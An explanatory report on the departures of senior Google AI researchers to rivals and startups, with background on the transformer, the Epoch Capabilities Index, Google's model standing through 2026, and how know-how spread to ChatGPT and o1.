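# Google's departing AI researchers: lost lead, preserved position or industry-wide spread of capability

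## Google's AI researchers and where they went

Google ran two of the most productive AI research groups of the 2010s, Google Brain and DeepMind. Their researchers invented or refined many of the methods behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, and a large share of the best known have since left. Some founded companies, and others joined OpenAI and Anthropic, now Google's most direct competitors. The departures go back to 2015. The most senior came in the summer of 2026, when three people who had shared the technical leadership of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, left within seven weeks of each other.

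### Google Brain, DeepMind and their merger

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project at Google X, the company's experimental lab. Jeff Dean, an engineer who had helped build Google's search infrastructure, started it with Google researcher Greg Corrado and Stanford professor Andrew Ng. The team worked on deep learning, in which a neural network, a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. In 2012 the team trained a large network on 10 million images from YouTube, and it learned to recognize cats even though nobody had labeled any. In 2013 Google bought a small company that Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had set up with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who both joined Brain.

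Demis Hassabis and his co-founders launched DeepMind in Britain in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it in 2014 for $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. Its specialty was reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error to earn a reward. DeepMind's researchers built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. For nine years after the purchase, DeepMind and Brain worked as separate groups under the same parent company.

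Google merged DeepMind and Brain on April 20, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the merger was the latest of several moves to keep from falling behind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis explained to employees in *Google DeepMind* that one team with the company's full computing resources would progress faster. Hassabis became head of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first major project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, which became Gemini. Hassabis (2023) wrote to staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the two teams had "laid much of the foundations of the current AI industry."

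### Transformers, frontier models and training compute

The best known of those foundations is the transformer, a design for neural networks that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Most earlier language systems were recurrent: they processed a sentence one word after another, and each step had to wait for the result of the step before. A transformer in training processes all the words at once. For every word the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query against the key of each word in the passage to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values using those weights. In "the river burst its bank," the word "bank" can thus take much of its meaning from "river." In symbols, the operation is

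Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, softmax is the function that produces the weights, and dₖ is the length of each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. Since no word has to wait for another, developers can spread the training over many chips, and they can train larger models on more text by adding more of them. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger of the two transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The best previous systems had scored more than two points lower.

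A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest measured capability at a given date. AlphaFold is advanced, but it is not a frontier model because it does only one kind of task. The frontier moves, so GPT-3 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2020 but is far below the frontier now.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger transformer for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and estimated the total at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about ten trillion operations per chip per second. The smaller one took 12 hours and about a seventh of that total. These were small amounts of compute even then. An earlier Google translation system that combined several trained networks had used about eight times as much compute as the larger transformer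 and scored lower. Frontier models now take vastly more, so a researcher who leaves Google with a full understanding of how to build one still needs somebody to pay for the chips.

### Departures to OpenAI and Anthropic

Sutskever left Google in 2015 to become research director of OpenAI, which its founders announced that December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in donations. Fortune (2015) named Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the backers and reported that OpenAI would make its advances public. The plan came from a dinner conversation at a California restaurant between Sutskever, Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others, according to the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*. OpenAI later built its GPT models on the transformer.

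Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah went from Google to Anthropic less directly, by way of OpenAI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a senior research scientist at Google Brain before he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, according to his own short biography. He and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 after quitting OpenAI, reportedly because they thought OpenAI had changed direction after taking an investment from Microsoft, according to Fortune's *Daniela and Dario Amodei*. Olah, another co-founder, worked at Google Brain and then led research at OpenAI on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

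Whether Anthropic counts as a product of Google's departures is partly a matter of judgment. Amodei and Olah trained at Google Brain, but their work at OpenAI led more directly to Anthropic's models. Google also has a financial stake in Anthropic, having invested $2 billion in it within a few years of its founding.

### The transformer's authors

*Attention Is All You Need* lists eight authors as equal contributors, and all eight left Google. Illia Polosukhin left in early 2017, before the paper came out, and his company, Near, built a blockchain. Aidan Gomez, who had worked on the transformer as an intern from the University of Toronto, co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019.

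Most of the others left in 2021. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped to start Adept and later founded a second company, Essential AI. Jakob Uszkoreit founded Inceptive, a biotechnology company. Noam Shazeer and another Google researcher, Daniel de Freitas, had built an early chatbot called LaMDA. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Shazeer left in frustration at how slowly Google was turning it into a product. He and de Freitas founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Llion Jones stayed until 2023, when he left to co-found Sakana AI in Tokyo. Łukasz Kaiser, who joined OpenAI, is the only one of the eight who never founded a company. The chip company NVIDIA, which brought members of the group together for a public discussion in March 2024, reported that they had by then spread across the industry, most of them as founders.

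Not every startup founded by former Google researchers aimed to develop frontier models. Inceptive and Near, for example, never set out to build general-purpose models. Not every departure was permanent, either. Shazeer returned to Google in 2024, when the company paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire some of its staff.

### The exits of 2026

David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees and a leading expert in reinforcement learning, left in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence. Two departures in June drew more attention because both men went directly to rivals. Shazeer, a vice president of engineering and co-leader of Gemini, announced on June 18 that he was joining OpenAI, less than two years after his return (The Next Web, *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*). Two days later, Jumper said he was going to Anthropic.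 Neither gave a public reason for leaving.

Nvidia hired the team of Essential AI, including Vaswani, at about the same time. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* treated that as ordinary startup consolidation and used the word "defections" only for Shazeer and Jumper. The distinction is useful because Vaswani had left Google years before, so his move took nothing further from Google, although it appeared in the same headlines.

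On August 5, 2026, Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate the cycle of proposing, running and learning from experiments. Pichai's message to staff mentioned only one other departure, that of Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior engineer and long-time collaborator of Dean's, but the startup's website listed four founders. Constantin (2026), in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, identified the other two as Quoc Le, an early member of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, who shared the technical leadership of Gemini with Dean. Dean had recruited Vinyals to Google 13 years earlier.

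Discovery Loop plans to start with machine learning research and then move on to other fields of science and engineering. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that by December 2 the company had a team of 43 and had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet. Google also supplies the company with cloud computing, and the two plan joint research on systems for machine learning. Google lost the four founders as employees but kept a financial and technical connection to their work, unlike with Shazeer at OpenAI.

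On the same day, Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, with responsibility for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. A Google spokesperson said that the handover and Dean's exit were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

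Reporters disagreed about how much the handover mattered. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* described a profound change at a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought it meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the unit day to day. The record before August mostly favors Peers. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, reported that Pichai had given Kavukcuoglu that post in June 2025 and that it already reported directly to him. Nolan (2026) likewise wrote that the announcement formalized a shift in Hassabis's role. Hassabis stayed inside Alphabet, so he is not one of the departures.

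The main moves were these:

| Who | When | Where to |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 2015 | OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah | Left Google before 2021 | OpenAI, then Anthropic (founded 2021) |
| Illia Polosukhin | Early 2017 | Near |
| Aidan Gomez | Company founded 2019 | Cohere |
| Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive |
| Noam Shazeer | October 2021 | Character.AI; back to Google in 2024 |
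| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI |
| Łukasz Kaiser | By early 2024 | OpenAI |
| David Silver | Early 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence |
| Noam Shazeer | June 2026 | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |

### Three claims about the departures

People who argue about what all this did to Google and to the AI industry tend to make one of three claims.

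- Lead eroded: Google once had the best AI models, and the departures cost it that lead, either because rivals gained the people who left or because Google's own work slowed without them. After Shazeer and Jumper resigned, Kahn reported that industry watchers were asking whether Google DeepMind was slipping out of the leading group.
- Position preserved: Google remains one of the strongest AI companies in spite of the departures, because it still has the chips, the money, the products and plenty of capable researchers. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, made this case to staff on the day Dean left. Hassabis wrote that Google was the only company with every layer of the business, from infrastructure to applications.
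- Capability spread: the departures increased the number of companies able to build frontier models. If that is true, a further question follows, which is whether having more capable rivals pushed every developer to move faster or take less care.

"Lead eroded" and "capability spread" can both be true, because the first describes the gap between Google and its nearest rival and the second describes how many companies are near the frontier. Suppose Google's best model scores 100 on an invented test, the nearest rival's scores 90 and everybody else's score below 70. Two years later Google's scores 120 and three rivals' score 123, 121 and 118. Google's 10-point lead has become a 3-point deficit, and the number of companies within five points of the top score has risen from one to four. A single resignation can contribute to both changes if it weakens Google's next model and helps a new company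 reach the frontier.

A lost lead and a spread of capability can also each happen alone. If one rival had reached 130 while the rest stayed far behind, Google would have lost its lead without capability spreading. If all three rivals had stopped at 118, capability would have spread while Google stayed in front. "Position preserved" contradicts "lead eroded" only if "position" means having the best model, since a company can fall to second or third on model quality and still have the most users.

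All three are also claims about cause, so the scores alone cannot settle them. They depend on what would have happened if the researchers had stayed at Google. OpenAI could still have read *Attention Is All You Need* in that case.

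## What counts as a lead, and how Google's has moved

People who say that Google has lost its lead in AI can mean at least four different things.

- Research lead: the company's researchers come up with more of the ideas that everybody else builds on.
- Model lead: the company's best released model is better than the best rival model. The size of the lead is a number of points on an index of capability, or a number of months.
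- Commercial lead: the company's AI products have more users or bring in more revenue.
- Resource lead: the company has more of what it takes to build the next model, mainly chips, data centers, data and money.

A company can hold some of these without the others, as Google did in 2021 and 2022. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and by 2021 they had a working chatbot, LaMDA. Google also had resources that no startup could match on its own: search advertising profits, a worldwide network of data centers, and its own AI chip, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit). OpenAI depended on Microsoft and other investors for the money to train its models. But Google had not yet turned LaMDA into a product when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had neither a leading released chatbot nor the users that came with one.

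Kahn wrote that ChatGPT put OpenAI in front "at least in the public imagination." The qualification is fair, because the launch gave OpenAI a commercial lead in chatbots but did not show that its researchers had better ideas, or even that its model was better than the ones Google had not released. The model lead counts only released models because outsiders cannot test the others, so a developer that holds back its best work will look weaker than it is.

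### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The most useful record of the model lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. No single benchmark can compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, because every strong model may now get nearly everything right on a test that was hard in 2023. Epoch AI solves this by using the results of models tested on several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is.

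Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test and 40% on a new one. Model B, tested only on the old one, also scores 80%. Model C, tested only on the new one, scores 60%. B and C have no test in common, but both can be compared with A. B is about as strong as A, and C is stronger than A, so C is probably stronger than B.

Epoch makes this kind of comparison for all the models and benchmarks at once. In simplified form, it expects a model's score on a benchmark to follow an S-shaped curve:

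score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and s is the slope, or how steeply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results together, and C becomes the model's ECI. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 150 should get 50%, a model at 155 should get 73%, and a model at 160 should get 88%. By 175 the expected score is over 99%, and the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

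The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task a model can finish about half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering (Epoch AI).

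The error margins are wide compared with the gaps between companies. In Epoch's data from mid-2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.43, with an interval from 150.88 to 160.43. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch adds models or benchmarks and refits the whole set, and the same model scores 153.99 in another Epoch dataset. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but it cannot fully correct for a developer that tunes its models to do well on popular benchmarks.

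Google DeepMind funded the paper that sets out the ECI's method, and researchers from its safety team helped write it. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. The scores are not obviously biased toward Google. In February 2026, Google's newest model ranked lower on the ECI than on the other widely used index.

### Google's best model against the best rival

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest lead on record. It came out on March 14, 2023, and had the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 more leading models through June 2026. None led for more than 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks. The public index has no scores for models released before 2023, so it cannot show whether Google had the best model before then. Based on provisional estimates, Epoch thinks it unlikely that any earlier model led for as long.

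Google had the top score twice in 2025, for about six weeks in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in late March with 144.63, two points above OpenAI's o1, and lost it to OpenAI's o3 on April 16. Gemini 3 Pro took it on November 18 and kept it for 23 days.

The table follows the gap from the release of GPT-5, using the mid-2026 scores. A plus sign means that Google was ahead.

| Date | Google's best model | Best rival model | Gap in ECI points |
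|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.17 | GPT-5, 150.00 | −3.83 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.43 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.48 | +2.95 |
| December 11, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.43 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.72 | −1.29 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.07 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.85 | −0.78 |
| March 5, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.07 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.91 | −2.84 |
| April 23, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.07 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.29 | −6.22 |

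The end of Gemini 3 Pro's lead is less clear-cut than "23 days" suggests. The standard version of GPT-5.2, released on the same day as the Pro version, scored 153.75, 0.32 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The intervals around the two scores are almost identical, and Gemini 3 Pro's own score varies by more than 0.32 points between Epoch datasets. Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top and does not test whether it is statistically significant.

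Epoch's tables from November 2026 make the change look more certain. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the model a score of 153 and still ranks it first on its release date. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives OpenAI's December 11 release a score of 157. So OpenAI probably retook the lead within a month, whichever set of scores is used.

In February 2026 the two main indexes disagreed about which model led. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third on the ECI when it came out, less than a point below the top. The Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, put it first with 57 points, four more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A little earlier the same index had shown a near tie, with GPT-5.2 on 50, Claude Opus 4.5 on 49 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48, as The Decoder's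 *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported. The indexes combine different tests, and when the best models are this close the choice of tests can decide the order, so it was as justified that winter to rank Google's model first as to rank it third.

By spring there was no such disagreement. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 60 on April 30 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still at 57, tied with Claude Opus 4.7.

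### How far behind Google was in June 2026

A gap in points is hard to picture, so analysts often convert it into months. One way is to take Google's best score on some date, find the day a rival first passed that score, and count the time between the two dates.

On June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Google was about four months behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Its highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 155.07, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model from May, had 154.89. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.55) and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (155.85), both released 124 days earlier on February 5, scored higher. At the end of 2025, the best rival score was GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.72, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

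Another way to measure the lag is to divide the gap in points by the usual rate of progress. Google was 6.22 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which is a little over five months of progress at 14 points a year. This method gives a longer lag than counting days because the top score rose faster than usual that spring. Google has some of the largest resources in the industry, but its lag was similar to that of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points since January (Epoch AI).

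Epoch's newer scores suggest a lag of about six months rather than four. By November 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had moved up to 156 and stood 38th of 240 models, but the OpenAI release of December 11, 2025, had moved up to 157. On those numbers a rival passed Google's June level in December, not February. A shift of one or two points makes this much difference because so many models had scores close to 155. The gap in points changes less. One intermediate set of scores, quoted by FutureSearch, had Claude Fable 5 in first place at 161, GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156, a gap of five points. The most precise estimate the evidence allows is roughly a lag of four to six months and a gap of five or six points.

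Even at its widest, the gap was within the error margins. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval, from 152.53 to 163.00, overlaps with those of GPT-5.5 Pro (158.43 to 170.30) and Claude Fable 5 (158.16 to 169.22) between about 158 and 163. Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal, though, and other evidence also placed Google behind. Nine models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5 Launches at #1* (2026) gives the new model 64.9 points, nearly five more than the best model from any other company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

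Kahn reported in June that Google's top models often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax. On the ECI, models from Anthropic and OpenAI did rank above Google's, but Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which scored 152.72 that month, did not. Google had slipped well down the index's list of models but was still third among companies.

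### Gemini 4 and two weeks in first place

Google stayed behind through the summer. It had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but released no new Pro-class model until the end of September. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took first place with 66 points on September 1, the four runners-up named by Artificial Analysis (2026) came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described the coming release as long-awaited after Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

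Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only scores from the same version of the index are safe to compare, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests from time to time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 57 in April and 30 in September, though the model had not become worse. Raschka, who keeps dated copies of the rankings, points out that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

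Argon scored 166 on the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That tied Claude Fable 5.1 and put Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February, although Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot. Fable 5.1 had come out about a month before Argon, so by the method used for June, Google was still at least a month behind when Argon was released.

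*Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees found Argon disappointing in real use, especially for coding, and that two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing," or tuning a model for test scores. Google denied that the model underperformed at coding.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, released four weeks later on October 27, offers some indirect evidence. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), about 60% of the weight now comes from private tests or hidden answers, which developers cannot easily tune for. Argon had tied GPT-6 Astra on the old version but scored 50 to Astra's 57 on the new one. We would expect this if Argon's earlier score had overstated its ability, but the new version also tests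 different skills, so the drop does not prove that Google tuned the model for the old tests.

The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, did better. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on October 28, it took first place with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. It had the best result on four of the index's nine tests, and was three points behind Opus 5.5 on a separate index of coding agents, an area where Google had usually done badly. Twelve days later, on November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place. Gemini 3 Pro had led the ECI for about twice as long a year earlier.

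Whether those twelve days count as a model lead depends on what "released" means. Google at first gave Argon and Carbon only to selected users, many of them in cybersecurity. If "released" means available to any paying customer, Opus 5.5 was still the best released model at the end of October.

In November, Google was close behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third on November 18, with a score of 61, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and subscribers could use it in Google's coding tool. On the coding agent index it scored 59, one point more than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, at an average cost of $6.86 per task compared with $15.47 and $12.61. A company that cared about the price of each finished task could reasonably have called Neon the best of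 the three for coding.

### Users

OpenAI still has more chatbot users than Google, as it has since 2022. It announced 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, a summary of its September developer conference. A month later, Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once or twice a month. But OpenAI must have at least as many monthly users as weekly ones, so it leads by at least 200 million, and probably by much more.

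Google has grown quickly without obviously catching up. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users a year earlier and has since grown by just over half. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, and has since grown by close to half, to 1.2 billion.

Many people also use Google's models outside the Gemini app, in Search and other products. Kahn thought this distribution would probably carry Google through as long as it could roughly match its rivals' technology. None of these counts measures revenue, since a person who uses a free chatbot once a week counts the same as a subscriber who uses it all day.

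### What "eroded" would mean for each lead

If Google's research lead eroded, the ideas behind the next generation of models would increasingly come from elsewhere. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to this because an idea can take years to reach a product. Five years passed between *Attention Is All You Need* and ChatGPT. If Google lost its best source of new ideas in the summer of 2026, that autumn's benchmark rankings would not show it.

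The resource lead would have eroded if rivals had caught up with Google in chips, data and money. Resignations can contribute to this only indirectly, by making a rival more attractive to investors.

The commercial lead is the hardest to describe as eroded. Google never led in chatbots, and its number of users has grown by hundreds of millions. The claim would have to be about search, with people asking ChatGPT things they used to look up on Google. Kahn thought in June that Google had already fought off that threat.

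Whether Google has lost its model lead depends on the starting date. Google was three points ahead in November 2025 and third a year later, but that lead lasted 23 days, and rivals have overtaken every leader since GPT-4 within about three months. The period from March to September 2026, when Google fell months behind and stayed there, is stronger evidence of erosion. The best-known departures are hard to blame for this because of the timing. The six-point gap had already opened by April 23, eight weeks before Shazeer announced that he was leaving, and Google closed much of it in the two months after Dean left.

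## How know-how leaves an AI lab

A researcher who changes jobs helps the new employer catch up only by bringing something it could not easily have got another way. AI developers already learn from each other's papers and code, and from gossip among their researchers. A product launch shows everybody that a method works, even if the developer keeps the details secret. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, which is called distillation.

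Economists call it a spillover when one company's research benefits another that has not paid for it. Hiring can cause a spillover because the new employer pays the researcher but not the lab where they learned the job.

### Published knowledge and tacit know-how

Published knowledge is whatever an outsider can learn from papers, code or released models. Tacit know-how is practical knowledge that nobody has written down, and it moves mainly with the people who have it.

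Much of the tacit know-how in AI concerns training large models. For example, a developer has to choose a data mixture, the proportions of web pages, books, code and other text that the model learns from. The developer may disclose which kinds of text it used, but finding good proportions takes many trial runs on smaller models. Failed experiments are also hard to learn about from outside, because papers mostly describe what worked. An outsider may spend weeks finding out that a promising idea stops helping once the model is large, while somebody who watched it fail can explain this in a minute.

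Keeping a large training run stable also takes experience. Chips break, and the model's error can suddenly jump after weeks of steady improvement. Engineers then have to decide whether to wait, return to a saved copy of the model or change the settings, and a bad decision wastes a lot of expensive computing.

The transformer depended on this kind of skill at first. The team's early versions did no better than the recurrent networks of the time until Shazeer joined and wrote his own version of the code. Uszkoreit later recalled that mechanisms like the transformer's showed no promise until a few experienced people had worked on them very carefully.

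Vaswani and colleagues then published much of this know-how in "Attention Is All You Need". They gave their training settings, released the code, and listed variations they had tried. Using a single attention calculation in each layer instead of eight parallel ones lowered the translation score by 0.9 BLEU points. Replacing their formula for the position of each word with learned numbers made almost no difference. Anybody who read the paper could skip both experiments. A lab can therefore publish much of its tacit know-how if it wants to.

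Published knowledge alone does not seem enough to build a frontier model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, although they can study everything that the leading companies publish. Some of those experiments must test the developers' own ideas, so the computing power used is only a rough sign of how much the leading companies' papers leave out.

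### From the transformer to GPT

Google's researchers released the transformer paper in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. None of the paper's eight authors worked at OpenAI between those dates. The paper lists six as Google employees. The other two were Gomez, the intern from Toronto, and Polosukhin, who had already left Google. Kaiser was the first of the eight to join OpenAI, in 2021, three years after the first GPT and a year after GPT-3.

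Radford, Narasimhan and two colleagues, all from OpenAI, wrote in the GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, that their model "largely follows the original transformer work." It had 12 layers and used only the half of the original design that produces text. It also used learned numbers for word positions, a change that had made almost no difference in Google's tests.

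Their main contribution was the way they trained it. Most language systems then needed thousands of examples that people had labeled by hand, which were scarce. Radford and colleagues first trained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books with no labels at all, by having it predict each next word from the words before it. In symbols, the training tried to make this sum as large as possible:

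L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is a word (or part of one) in the text, k is the number of earlier words the model can use, and Θ is the network's adjustable numbers. The sum is large when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. The researchers then trained the same model briefly on small labeled datasets for particular tasks, such as answering exam questions. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, including some from systems designed for a single task.

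Ilya Sutskever, a former Google employee and co-author of the GPT paper, suggested that Alec Radford try the transformer soon after Google published it. Sutskever had left Google in 2015, before the transformer was developed, so he cannot have brought the design with him. Many other people read the transformer paper the year it came out without building GPT, but Sutskever knew members of the transformer team and had written papers with Kaiser on related problems, which probably helped him see early what the design was good for.

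OpenAI got the transformer architecture from a published paper, and would have got it even if all eight authors had stayed at Google. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also used the published architecture, although Dario Amodei, who led the work on both, had come from Google Brain.

### Former Google researchers on ChatGPT and o1

The case that people mattered is stronger for ChatGPT. Soon after the launch, The Information reported that OpenAI had quietly hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before, and that they were "instrumental in tweaking the chatbot" for its November 2022 release. Business Insider named the five as Barret Zoph, Liam Fedus, Luke Metz, Jacob Menick and Rapha Gontijo Lopes. The word "instrumental" comes from a single anonymous source, but the credits give it some support. OpenAI (2022) thanked almost 90 people in its launch announcement, with all five among the first 12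 names and Kaiser much further down.

The credits do not list what any of the five did. ChatGPT came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, so if they arrived in the months before the launch, they probably had little to do with that model and worked on turning it into a chatbot.

OpenAI described how it trained its chatbot. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers also ranked alternative answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot until the second model scored its answers highly.

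OpenAI had already used almost the same method for an earlier model, InstructGPT, so the newcomers did not bring the basic method from Google, though they may well have made it work better or sooner. Google had its own unreleased chatbot by then, which suggests that the company had enough people who could build one.

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Nine people with a documented past at Google appear in the credits for ChatGPT, o1 or both:

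| Researcher | Credit on ChatGPT | Credit on o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasz Kaiser | Yes | Leadership |
| Liam Fedus | Yes | Leadership |
| Barret Zoph | Yes | Executive leadership |
| Luke Metz | Yes | Contributor |
| Rapha Gontijo Lopes | Yes | Contributor |
| Jacob Menick | Yes | None |
| Ilya Sutskever | None | Foundational contributor |
| Jason Wei | None | Foundational contributor |
| Hyung Won Chung | None | Foundational contributor |

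OpenAI lists 21 foundational contributors to o1, of whom at least three, or one in seven, had worked at Google. The true number may be higher, since neither set of credits includes former employers.

Their earlier work is easier to trace than that of the ChatGPT five. Wei was a research scientist at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023 and is best known for chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Chung worked on PaLM, one of Google's large language models, and helped build a system for large-scale model training, according to The Org's *Hyung Won Chung*. People learn how to keep a large training run stable in that sort of job. Kaiser helped write the code that Google released with the transformer, and at OpenAI he also worked on GPT-4 and the coding model Codex, according to Ingeniøren's *Lukasz Kaiser*.

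Kaiser (2025), in *Learning Powerful Models*, explained how the work on reasoning began. At some point between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues tested models on school math problems, and the models got about 35% right. Larger models did better, but the trend suggested that reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the internet did not hold enough text to train a model of that size. They settled instead on letting the models write a chain of thought before answering.

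The team used reinforcement learning to train the model's chain of thought. The model tries a problem, a checker compares its answer with the correct one, and the training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The usual training method, which nudges each number in the network toward a better answer, does not work directly on a chain of thought because the model picks one whole word at a time.

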